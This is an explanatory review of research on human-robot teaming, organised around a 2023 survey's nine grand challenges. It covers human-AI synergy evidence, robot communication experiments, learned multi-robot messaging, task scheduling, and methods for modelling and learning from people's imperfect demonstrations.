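# "Human-Robot Teaming: Grand Challenges", the 2023 review by Matthew Gombolay and coauthors

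## The review and its idea of a human-robot team

Human-robot teaming is the branch of robotics that deals with people and robots that depend on each other and adjust to each other as they work toward a shared goal. Its uses include factory assembly, hospital work, search and rescue, and military operations. Such robots are still rare. In 2023, most industries with robots kept them in cages or away from people to avoid accidents.

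*Human-Robot Teaming* (Natarajan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023), a review in *Current Robotics Reports*, names nine "grand challenges" in getting from those caged machines to robots that work as teammates. Seven of the nine authors worked at Georgia Tech, including Matthew Gombolay, who leads its CORE Robotics Lab. The other two, Reed Jensen and Kimberlee Chestnut Chang, worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre where, according to Georgia Tech, Gombolay had earlier adapted research for the US Navy. The US Department of Defense paid for the work through an Air Force contract. The review surveys about 340 works and reports no new experiment, so its conclusions depend on the studies it cites and on its authors' judgement about which problems matter.

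The nine challenges are:

1. Communication: how, when and what people and robots should tell each other.
2. Modelling human behaviour: working out what a person wants and will do, including when the person acts irrationally.
3. Long-term interaction: learning new tasks, and keeping up with a person who changes over weeks or years.
4. Scalability: making methods work for large teams with very different members.
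5. Safety: preventing injury without halting the robot whenever someone comes near, and making people feel safe too.
6. Privacy: adapting to a person without misusing the data that this takes.
7. Ethics: who answers for a joint decision, how to prevent overreliance, and whom a design leaves out.
8. Metrics and benchmarking: how to tell whether a team works well, and how to compare one method with another.
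9. Human social and psychological wellbeing: robots' manners, and what happens to the people they replace or join.

The review has no separate headings for trust, explainability, coordination or learning from people. Trust comes up under behaviour modelling, privacy, ethics and metrics, and coordination mostly under communication and scalability. Teaching a robot by example appears under long-term interaction and safety. This is a little odd, because Gombolay's lab works on the last three of these four topics. His Georgia Tech faculty profile, *Matthew Gombolay*, lists three research aims: robots that learn new skills from demonstrations by all sorts of users, robots that understand and support people through explainable AI, and methods for coordinating human-robot teams. Much of what the wider field studies is also not visible in the nine headings. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026),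 in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cite the nine challenges among earlier syntheses and then review 104 studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025. Researchers examined performance most often, followed by trust, then explainability and transparency.

Natarajan and colleagues end with a rough order of priorities. They expect explainable AI to help with several challenges at once. They place algorithms that adapt to the individual user in the short term, and larger teams, privacy and sociable robots later, but they do not argue for this order. Leaving privacy until later looks awkward, because they also say that an algorithm can adapt to a user only with detailed records of that user's habits, which makes privacy urgent.

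A robot that hands parts to a worker on an assembly line can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. People also have policies in this sense. Engineers often represent the robot's goal by a *reward function*, a numerical score of how good each outcome is. They may use *learning from demonstration*, which means training the robot from the worker's examples or corrections instead of programming each behaviour. Those examples may include *suboptimal behaviour*, actions that serve a person's own goal less well than other available actions, such as reaching for a far bin out of habit when a nearer one holds the same part.

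The worker needs *situational awareness*, which means knowing what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to come next. *Workload* is the mental and physical effort a task demands. A *shared mental model* is team members' common understanding of the task and of each other. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, divide it into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. *Explainable AI* refers to methods that let people see how an AI system reaches its decisions. One purpose is *calibrated trust*, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. A team is *heterogeneous* if its members differ in abilities, sensors or roles, as people and robots always do.

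### What counts as a team

Natarajan and colleagues exclude some robots because they do not fit "our definition of teaming", but they never state the definition. They instead require that people and robots in an effective team understand and support each other, build and maintain shared mental models, and make long-term plans that they can change as they go, all with due regard for safety, privacy and ethics. These requirements do not explain what distinguishes an ineffective team from a group that is not a team.

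Some cobots (collaborative robots, built to share a workspace with people) slow down or stop when somebody approaches. Natarajan and colleagues hold that such a robot can assist people but not team with them, so it falls outside their definition. This seems right, because the robot reacts to a body at a certain distance and would react the same way to a passer-by with no part in the job.

They also exclude robots placed in people's homes for longer periods, citing a month-long trial with children, because they consider the interaction limited. Yet they treat a receptionist robot that greets a visitor, asks about the visit and leads the way as an ad hoc team, one formed for a single occasion. It is hard to find a rule that supports both decisions. A month with a child involves far more contact than a walk down a corridor, and far more opportunity for mutual adjustment. If the receptionist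 and visitor are called a team only as a modelling convenience, the home robot and child could be too. A definition based on dependence, a shared goal and mutual adjustment works better. It excludes the cobot that slows down, includes the receptionist, and judges the home robot's case by what the robot and the child actually did.

Research on human-AI teams, which need not include a robot, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by four features that psychologists use to classify human teams: how members depend on each other's work, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how they communicate. Five of the resulting types included at least three experiments each.

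| Type, in Hughes and Habli's terms | Members | How the work interlocks | Roles | Leadership | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | One after the other | Distinct | One leader | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All together | Distinct | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Distinct | One leader | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
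| Group equanimity | Three or more | All together | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

In a typical experiment with an AI assistant, the AI suggests what an image contains and the person makes the final decision. The person could do the whole job alone, and Hughes and Habli find it difficult to say what makes such an AI more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the experiments (46%) did not study teams if, as a common definition requires, the AI must act as a teammate and have abilities that the person lacks. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because one researcher did all the coding and the sample includes only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, which leaves out robot studies under other names.

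Hughes and Habli go further. With enough goodwill, they argue, one could find "interdependence" between a person and a calculator or an automatic light, and they doubt that it helps to describe machines in terms made for human groups. Kargarnovin and colleagues disagree. They want people to regard AI as a genuine teammate, and they mention military users who struggled to monitor AI systems and to trust them appropriately. Those difficulties are a reason for better displays and training, but it is less clear what the word "teammate" would add. It might encourage people to expect an understanding that the machine does not have.

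Engineers who write specifications can partly avoid the dispute by asking what the system must do. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers. They kept a requirement only if it supported coordinated roles, shared responsibility or distributed decisions towards a common objective. Thirty-five requirements concern showing the robot's status to the person, while five concern passing information about the person to the robot and nine concern the robot's monitoring of human performance. If a team needs mutual understanding, these sources mainly cover the person's understanding of the robot.

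### Whether the team beats its best member

The argument for building these teams rests on a premise in the review's abstract that people and robots have different advantages, and that teams make the best use of them. The first claim is easy to accept, since robots are stronger and more durable, and people are better at handling social situations. The second is contentious because a team can do worse than its better member would have done alone, and Natarajan and colleagues present no comparison that rules this out.

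*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person with an AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the combination does better than either alone. The premise depends on synergy. The largest body of evidence on synergy, which concerns people working with AI systems in general, is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

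The average combines two opposite results, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this split as the decisive finding. When the person was better than the AI at the task, the combination gained 0.46 over the person alone, but when the AI was better, the combination lost 0.54 against the AI alone. Working together also hurt performance on decision tasks and improved it on content creation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, a hint that the problem might be fading.

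The shortfall persists in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis. It puts the gain over people alone at 0.53, from 1,955 measured effects. Only 171 of these came with a test of the AI working alone, and in those the human-AI combination trailed the better member by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so the result doesn't prove that the shortfall has grown. Results also vary widely between experiments. About 94% of the variation in the synergy figures reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so an average is a poor guide to how a particular team will perform.

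This is partly because people are bad at telling when to defer to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. In another, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully. People also discount correct advice. Synergy is still possible. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because the two make different errors, which cancel out. Those groups combined several judgements, whereas each radiologist had to decide whether to believe one machine.

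These averages apply only to some human-robot teams, because a researcher can test for synergy only if the machine can do the job by itself. In much physical teamwork it can't. When a robot holds up a heavy panel and a worker fastens it, neither could have finished alone, so the premise that the team outperforms either member is true almost by definition. The premise is weakest where the robot contributes a judgement that a person may overrule, such as where to search next after an earthquake. As machines improve, there will be more tasks of this second kind on which the team does worse than its better member would alone.

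### Measuring a team

Researchers judge a team partly by how long it takes to finish, how accurate it is, and how much of the time its members work concurrently. They also measure heart rate and skin conductance for clues to a person's state, and ask people about safety, trust, acceptance and workload. The NASA Task Load Index is a common measure of workload. A person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, then compares these in pairs to say which mattered more. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the ratings weighted by those comparisons.

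Two tests measure situational awareness. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter pauses the task, asks participants what is going on and what will happen next, and scores their answers against the facts. In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, participants rate their own awareness. SART is easier to run, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, so a confident person who has missed something important may still score well.

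Both tests measure only the person's view of the robot, so a team could get full marks even if the robot had never detected its partner. Natarajan and colleagues point out that a robot cannot easily express what it believes about its human teammates or the world. An engineer can read a robot's estimate of its own position, but a policy learned by a neural network may contain no separate entry for "the worker is about to turn left", which leaves nothing to check against the truth or the worker's own account. Natarajan and colleagues hope that explainable AI will eventually make a robot's beliefs readable enough to measure how far they overlap with a person's. They add that measures designed for one person and one robot miss what happens inside larger groups.

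Benchmarks, the standard tests that let researchers compare methods, are also scarce. Shared benchmarks helped image recognition and language processing advance, but human-robot teams do very different jobs, and physical test sites are laborious to set up. Robotics competitions measure performance but often leave out safety and the human side. Many researchers have turned to video games, such as the cooking game *Overcooked* and *Minecraft*, where Gombolay's lab ran an experiment on explanations. Natarajan and colleagues question whether results from such settings hold for real robots, since perceived safety, communication and physical workload may differ.

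### The same task in a building and on a screen

Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, tested that doubt directly. They had 28 people guard computer servers in two university buildings. Half worked on foot with real robots, and half worked on a screen in a replica built from the buildings' plans. Small wheeled robots patrolled the server rooms, sent video to a monitoring room and alerted the participant's phone when they detected a "hacker". The hacker needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to compromise a server, and the participant could interrupt by coming within a metre. The servers also kept heating up. Participants could cool a server from the monitoring room at temperatures up to 80°C, but above that they had to walk to it. The researchers matched each virtual walking speed to the participant's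 own. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials, each paused four times for SAGAT questions.

The two groups scored similarly on most measures. In the last trial, the score for keeping hackers out averaged 0.88 in the building and 0.91 on the screen, and neither trust nor situational awareness differed significantly. Workload in that trial was higher in the building, at about 70 points out of 100 against 58, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and an analysis of all three trials together found no significant difference between the groups. The groups differed much more clearly in the kind of workload they reported. People in the building reported more physical demand and people at the screen more mental demand, so the concern about physical workload raised in the review was justified.

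The similar scores are weak evidence that the two settings are equivalent. With 14 people in each group, the test would miss a true difference of three quarters of a standard deviation about half the time. People also behaved differently in the two settings. In the building, most settled in the monitoring room and watched the displays, while those at the screen more often patrolled and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear. Dallas and colleagues found that better situational awareness was associated with better performance on the screen, but they found no such link in the building.

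The two groups also thought of the robots differently. One participant in the building called them "glorified security cameras" and another compared them to pagers. Participants at the screen tended to speak of assistants, and one complained of "a pretty bad teammate" that had failed to spot an intruder in time. The researchers who coded these remarks knew which group each speaker belonged to, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, people who thought of the robots as assistants did not do detectably better than those who thought of them as cameras, which gives some support to Hughes and Habli's suspicion that the teammate label makes little difference.

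The difference in strategy is the more serious problem for anyone who builds a benchmark. A robot trained with the people at the screen would learn to help partners who patrol, but in the real building most of its partners would be sitting in the monitoring room.

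## Communication and coordination as teams grow

When robots patrol a building and a guard stays in a monitoring room, the guard knows only what the robots send. Natarajan and colleagues divide the design of these messages into three questions: how, when, and what to communicate.

Human-robot teammates can communicate through speech, gesture, gaze, displays, or short discrete messages from a fixed set of codes. Most people find speech natural, but it is ambiguous, and people must train before they can use the hand signals of soldiers or divers. Teammates can send messages at fixed intervals, which others can anticipate, or in response to events. Too many messages raise workload and distract people from their surroundings, while too few lower situational awareness. Messages can convey observations, intended actions, goals, or whole experiences, which are records of the situations a robot met,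 what it did, and how well that turned out.

Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building with a rescue crew and finds a blocked corridor. If it reports once a minute, a rescuer may head for that corridor for up to a minute before learning that it is blocked. An immediate message removes the delay, but if the robot announced every obstacle to everyone, the report that mattered would get lost among the others. If the robot sends nothing, the crew can't tell whether the corridor is clear or the radio is broken. A sensible design would alert only the people whose route runs through the corridor, mark it on a map for the rest, and send a brief regular signal to show that the robot still works.

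The content of a message also matters. "Corridor 4 blocked" helps anyone who planned to go that way, and adding "taking the east stairs" keeps a second searcher from covering the same stairs. The robot's full record might help another robot learn, but rescuers don't have time to read it. If a detour would take four minutes and a person nearby could clear the debris in one, the robot should ask for help, unless that person is treating a casualty. The robot therefore needs some idea of what the person is doing before it interrupts.

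### Robots that speak under time pressure

Gombolay's lab tested robot communication under extreme time pressure in *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (Lee, Paleja and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 42 people played doubles table tennis with a robot arm. Either partner could return the ball, and the person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to go for it. In half the trials the robot called "Mine" or "Got it" when it was about to swing. The calls lowered the team's score (p = 0.037) and made people feel less safe (p = 0.009).

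Lee and colleagues suspect that the calls overloaded players who were already judging the ball's path. Players may also have lost points by stepping back when the robot called "Mine" and then missed. This would fit the finding that the calls did most of their harm when the researchers had made the robot clumsy, so that it returned only 30% of balls in the shared zone, compared with 65% at its best. People left slightly more balls to the robot when it called, but the difference was not significant. The calls had no detectable effect on trust (p = 0.497), although Georgia Tech publicised the experiment as showing that people may not trust a robot's explanation of what it is about to do.

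Two experiments from 2025 gave people more time. Both used a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley of emergency supplies fitted with a speaker and drawer lights, which a person secretly controlled. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, had 84 people practise resuscitation on a manikin, in 26 sessions of three or four. Each team worked under three conditions:

- lights to show which drawer held an item, and speech for medication reminders;
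- speech for the drawer, and lights for the reminders;
- no help from the cart.

Workload was lowest when the cart spoke the drawer number and flashed its reminders, and highest when it gave no help. The experiment cannot show whether the spoken locations or the flashed reminders made the difference, because the researchers changed both at once. They also treated teammates' ratings as independent, which probably overstates the statistical certainty. In a pilot with 19 people, "Kindly open drawer 1" took so long that participants rummaged through the drawers while the cart was still talking, so the researchers shortened it to "Drawer 1".

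*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of robotic carts at a two-day medical training event with 115 participants. Teams of nine or ten spent 15 minutes trying to save a simulated infant while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted. Four teams had a cart that spoke, four had one with lights, and four had an ordinary cart. People reported less effort with speech than with lights (p = 0.021) or the ordinary cart (p = 0.019). However, the researchers obtained only 45 workload questionnaires, and the effect on all the workload measures tested together was not significant (p = 0.086). Frustration was slightly higher with the robot, though not significantly. People sometimes asked for items that were not in the cart, and it had no phrase for telling them so.

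These results support the review's view that the channel matters, but they show little about frequency because neither experiment varied it. Neither reported whether teams found supplies sooner. The results also complicate the warning that communication adds to workload. A spoken drawer number seems to have reduced workload, probably because it answered a question somebody already had, whereas the table-tennis calls came unasked, to people with no time to listen.

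### A learned code for unlike robots

Robots can exchange messages much faster than people, but robots of different types may have no common way to describe what they sense. Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication*, introduced HetNet, a method by which a heterogeneous team learns what to send while it learns the task. In the form it reached in 2022, it works as follows:

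1. The software represents the team as a graph. Each robot is a point labelled with its type, and a link joins any two robots within communication range. The links have types too, so scout-to-scout differs from scout-to-firefighter.
2. Each robot condenses its current and recent inputs into a list of numbers, using a neural network shared by all robots of its type.
3. An encoder for the sender's type compresses the list into a short string of zeros and ones.
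4. A decoder for the receiver's type turns the string into numbers that the receiver can use.
5. The receiver weights each message by its learned relevance, adds it to its own information, and calculates a probability for each action open to it.

Robot *j* updates its list *h*<sub>j</sub> to σ(*Wh*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>jk</sub>*m*<sub>jk</sub>), where *m*<sub>jk</sub> is the decoded message from robot *k*, α<sub>jk</sub> is its weight, *W* is a learned matrix for *j*'s type, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. During training, an extra network that takes the whole situation as input evaluates the robots' actions. After training, the robots act without this network and rely on their own inputs and messages.

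The 2021 test was a simulated hunt in which some robots could see the prey and others were blind but could capture it. HetNet teams needed 10.0 steps on average, compared with 11.0 for the better of two rival methods. The robots' messages still consisted of ordinary decimal numbers. Seraj, Wang and colleagues introduced messages made of zeros and ones in the 2022 version, *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming*. Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026) report that this cuts the bits sent per round by a factor of 200 in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, an updated release of a 2024 journal article.

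The same article extended the method to ten robots and tested it on unreliable channels. With 16-bit messages and moderate random noise, performance fell by only 4.6%, but it fell much more when noise grew with distance. The researchers also reran their older training method and could not fully reproduce its published results, so those figures deserve some caution.

No people took part in these tests, and a person could not simply join such a team, because the meaning of the 16-bit messages exists only in the trained encoders and decoders. If people could read the messages, a human teammate could act on them or correct a mistaken one, and investigators could find out after an accident what the robots had told each other. Readable messages could also fit in 16 bits, with three bits for one of eight conditions, such as "blocked" or "need help", and 13 for one of 8,192 places on a map. However,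 engineers would have to decide beforehand what the robots can report, and they might leave out something useful that the robots would have learned to send.

### Who talks to whom

A team of 20 has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If it splits into four groups of five, and each leader talks to the other four members of the group and to the other three leaders, the team needs only 22 links, 16 within the groups and six between leaders. Even if everyone within each group talks to everyone else, the total is only 46.

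| Control of a 20-member team | Links | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Central: one coordinator directs the other 19 | 19 | The whole team depends on one coordinator, who faces an enormous planning problem |
| Decentralised: anyone may talk to anyone | up to 190 | Nobody has the full picture, messages multiply, and two members may do the same job |
| Semi-centralised: four groups with leaders | 22 | News travels more slowly between groups, and spare help in one may not reach another |

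Central control needs the fewest links, but it is fragile and requires solving a large planning problem. People make it harder still, because they can decline a route that a central planner could simply load into a robot. Natarajan and colleagues note that semi-centralised teams can keep working when communication fails, though less efficiently. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a rescue crew with bad radio reception. News of the blocked corridor might have to pass through two leaders before it reached a rescuer in another group, but losing one leader would cut off only four members, compared with nineteen under central control.

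Larger teams are also harder to train because of the *credit assignment problem*, the difficulty of working out whose actions caused a shared result. Suppose ten robots put out a fire quickly because one scout sent a timely warning, even though three others wandered about. If all ten receive the same reward, the learning algorithm reinforces the wandering along with the warning. Separate rewards make credit clearer, but a scout rewarded only for finding fires may not learn to report them.

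In the 2026 HetNet article, this trade-off changes with task size. The rival methods did better with a shared reward on small tasks and with individual rewards on larger ones. HetNet still worked with shared rewards on the larger tasks, partly because it was first trained on a small one. In one case, this reduced the samples it needed from about 15 million to 3 million. That is still far too many for people to supply, so a human-robot team would have to do most of its learning with simulated partners.

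### Scheduling people who improve

Assigning tasks also becomes harder with scale. Ten tasks can be divided among four workers in about a million ways (4<sup>10</sup>), and forty tasks in about 10<sup>24</sup>, not counting the order in which they are done. Because of deadlines and required waits, one bad assignment can disrupt many later ones. The general problem is NP-hard, and known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Large teams therefore settle for good schedules without proof that they are the best.

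People's task times change with practice. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), in *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies*, modelled the time a person takes as *y* = *c* + *ke*<sup>−β*i*</sup>, where *i* is the number of earlier attempts, *c* is the time the person eventually approaches, *k* is how much time practice can save, and β is how quickly they learn. A worker with *c* = 100 seconds, *k* = 60 and β = 0.5 takes 160 seconds on the first attempt and about 108 on the fifth. A colleague who always takes 125 seconds is faster at first, so a scheduler that always picks the faster person would never give the first worker the practice needed to become faster. The slower starter's total time falls below the colleague's only at the sixth attempt.

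Liu and colleagues' scheduler starts from the average learning curve and adjusts it to each person as results come in. It then searches for a schedule that finishes early, is very likely to meet its deadlines, and gives people some tasks they have not tried. To check many candidates quickly, it uses a cautious estimate of finishing times. For 75 tasks, this estimate took under 0.1 seconds to compute, compared with about 200 seconds for a more exact calculation, and was roughly 8% higher.

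In an experiment with the scheduler, 90 people worked in pairs to assemble LEGO kits over five rounds while a robot fetched the parts. One version of the scheduler always used the apparently fastest assignment, one kept trying new assignments, and one tried new assignments early and then stopped. People rated teamwork as more fluent with the version that kept trying new assignments than with the version that never did (p = 0.023). The effect on trust was not significant (p = 0.086).

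Liu and colleagues also credit exploration with greater efficiency, but this claim goes beyond their results. Continual exploration and no exploration both improved completion times more than exploration that stopped halfway, and the paper doesn't report a significant difference between the first two. The fluency result may also partly reflect the robot's wording. The robot introduced exploratory schedules with "We're going to try to mix it up" and the others by referring to how long people had taken, and some participants may have preferred the friendlier announcement.

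Altundas, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams*, used HybridNet, which the lab developed in 2022, to handle larger schedules. One neural network processes a graph of the tasks, workers and time limits. A second repeatedly picks a worker and then a task, and predicts how each choice changes the situation, so the graph does not have to be rebuilt every time. Training was about ten times faster than for a version that rebuilt it.

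In simulations with two robots and two people of varying speed, HybridNet, a learned scheduler, found workable schedules for 23.5% of problems with about 40 tasks, compared with 1.15% for a simple rule that always takes the task with the earliest deadline. On problems with about ten tasks, the advantage nearly disappeared (80% against 76%), and the simple rule had the shorter average completion time, even after a penalty for its failures. HybridNet is useful mainly when there are many tasks. How it would perform with many workers is unknown, because every team had four members and the people were simulated.

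### Adding a second person

Sheng and Paleja (2026) did add a real person in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. Their program learned to play *Overcooked* with simulated partners, and its training addressed the credit problem directly. An agent earned a bonus when its action made an important follow-up by a teammate more likely than the situation alone would predict. Putting an onion within a partner's reach could therefore earn a bonus long before anyone served a soup. In a later stage, the program learned to recognise which of its simulated teams the current play resembled, and it earned another bonus for steering play towards the style of the high-scoring teams.

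Thirty people then played in three kitchens with a machine partner, ten individually and twenty in pairs. Each person or pair tried the new program and two earlier ones trained mainly on a wide variety of partners. With one person, the new program scored significantly higher than both in a kitchen that required a long chain of handovers (251 points, against 217 and 174). With two people, it scored significantly higher in a different kitchen, where players needed each other to finish a dish (479, against 435 and 423). The other eight of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, but with only ten teams of each size, this is weak evidence that the programs performed equally well.

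When a second person joins a team of one person and one machine, the machine must fit into an arrangement that the two people are working out between themselves. But a team of three needs no sub-teams or leaders, and Sheng and Paleja banned speech, so nobody could be overloaded with messages. Their method estimates how much each member influences every other, which requires two estimates for a pair, six for a team of three, and 380 for a team of 20. They acknowledge that much larger teams will need an approximation that takes less computation.

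## Modelling people and learning from them

To coordinate with its teammates, a robot has to predict what they will do. It can learn a person's policy by copying what the person does in each situation, most simply through *behavioural cloning*. It can also infer the goal behind the behaviour and represent it as a reward function, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

Goals carry over to new situations better than policies do. Suppose a worker always reaches left for screws because the bin is there. If someone moves the bin to the right, a robot that has copied the worker's policy will keep reaching left, while a robot that has inferred that the worker wants screws will look for the bin. But goals are harder to learn, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The worker might want screws or might just dislike reaching to the right, and further observation may not reveal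 which.

Moving the bin would resolve this ambiguity. Researchers already knew that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that chooses the environment for each new demonstration by how much the demonstration would reveal about the reward. The method needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

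A single action can also serve goals at several levels. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rescue in which an operator steers a ground robot around debris. One joystick movement is at once a turn, a way to avoid debris, a choice of stability over speed, and part of an attempt to reach a survivor. A robot that recognises only the turn can copy it. If it also recognises that the operator is trying to reach a survivor, it could send a drone to look for a better route. The paper illustrates these levels with one mission and does not test how well a robot can infer them.

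### What the person thinks the robot wants

A *first-order* model represents what a person wants or believes, while a *second-order* model represents what the person thinks the robot wants or believes. Psychologists call the human ability to reason about other minds this way *theory of mind*.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) worked on a first-order model of belief, which a robot uses to estimate what a human teammate believes about a household. They tried it in simulation and on a real robot. For example, if somebody moves a cup after the teammate has left the kitchen, a robot with such a model could infer that the teammate still expects the cup to be in its old place.

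Second-order models matter when people need to understand the robot's intentions. A robot heading for the left of two neighbouring doors might veer left early, even if this makes its path longer, so that a person can tell sooner where it is going. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats this as a goal in itself. The robot plans its actions so that an observer will correctly infer what it is trying to do.

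A user study in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) suggests that such models help modestly. People taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards by colour, shape, number or fill. Teachers often assume that a learner has understood more than it has, so one version, the second-order learner, kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew. When this estimate differed from its actual knowledge, it told the teacher which feature they seemed to be teaching and which alternative it had not ruled out. Two simpler learners also made two statements at a time, but one learner made them at moments chosen by the second-order model and the other at random moments.

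The researchers analysed data from 30 people. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the two simpler learners (p < 0.003 in both comparisons). They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. However, sessions with it were no shorter, and they were no more confident in their teaching. Many said they could not tell the learners apart. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and nobody worked with a physical robot.

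### Errors that do not average out

Many methods for inferring goals rely on *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, which is the assumption that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to *e*<sup>β*V*(*a*)</sup>, where *V*(*a*) is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

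If one of two actions is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the person picks the better one with probability *e*<sup>β</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>β</sup> + 1). This is 50% when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. A robot applies the rule in reverse to find values that would make the observed choices likely. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the difference in value is 1 if β is 1 but only 1/3 if β is 3, so a wrong guess about the person's reliability, β, distorts the inferred goal.

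*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for a good enough result instead of the best one. The formula describes the most random pattern of choice that still gives such a person a satisfactory average reward, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

Natarajan and colleagues object that people depart from rational behaviour systematically, because of cognitive biases, time pressure and limited processing capacity. For example, suppose two people are teaching a robot to drive, and the correct steering angle at the start of a bend is 20 degrees. The first teacher gives angles that vary randomly around 20 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. After 100 corrections, the average will typically be within about one degree of the correct angle. The second teacher always steers half a second too late, so the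 wheel is still at zero when it should be at 20, and the average stays at zero however many corrections the robot receives. More data makes the robot more certain of the wrong angle. If it is inferring goals, it may also conclude that the driver likes to run wide in bends.

Theory supports this. Villin and colleagues prove that the error from having too few demonstrations shrinks roughly in proportion to their number, but an expert's mistakes leave a further error proportional to how far the expert falls short.

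Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who could take a short route to work but walks a longer one four days in a row. If a noisily rational model already includes the person's preference for short walks, it will still predict the short route on the fifth day, because it treats each longer walk as a separate mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies, so "always take the longer route" has its own probability, which rises each time the person takes that route.

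They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens. The noisily rational model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of human play, although it had to adapt to each player within a game of less than three minutes. But Laidlaw and Dragan had given their model the players' goal. A robot that hasn't been given the goal can't determine from four mornings of evidence whether the walker takes the longer route out of habit or because it passes a park.

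Adjusting β does not solve this problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on people's judgements, describes methods that vary β with the type of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. A lower β would make a robot give less weight to the late driver's corrections but would not move them half a second earlier. To make that shift, the robot needs some cases in which it already knows the right answer.

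### MIND MELD

Gombolay's lab supplied such cases in Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), *MIND MELD*. Their method learns how each person's corrections go wrong and adjusts them before the robot learns from them:

1. People watch recorded drives by a simulated car and turn a steering wheel to show what it should have done. Planning software calculates the correct steering for every moment of these calibration drives.
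2. A neural network learns to predict the difference between the correct steering and each person's steering. Its inputs are the person's corrections just before and after each moment, and a short list of numbers that describes the person's style.
3. During training, a second part of the network has to recover those numbers from the person's corrections and errors. This pushes the numbers to capture something real about the style, such as lateness or a tendency to turn too far.
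4. A new person completes the same calibration drives. The software now leaves the network alone and adjusts only the numbers that describe this person.
5. The person teaches the car a new task. The software adds the predicted difference to each correction, and the car learns from the result.

The corrections that come after each moment are essential for a late driver, who responds to a bend only once the car is in it. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) had first tested the idea on artificial drivers who steered late or early, and too much or too little. The numbers separated these styles, and the adjusted corrections were 55% better on drives not used in training.

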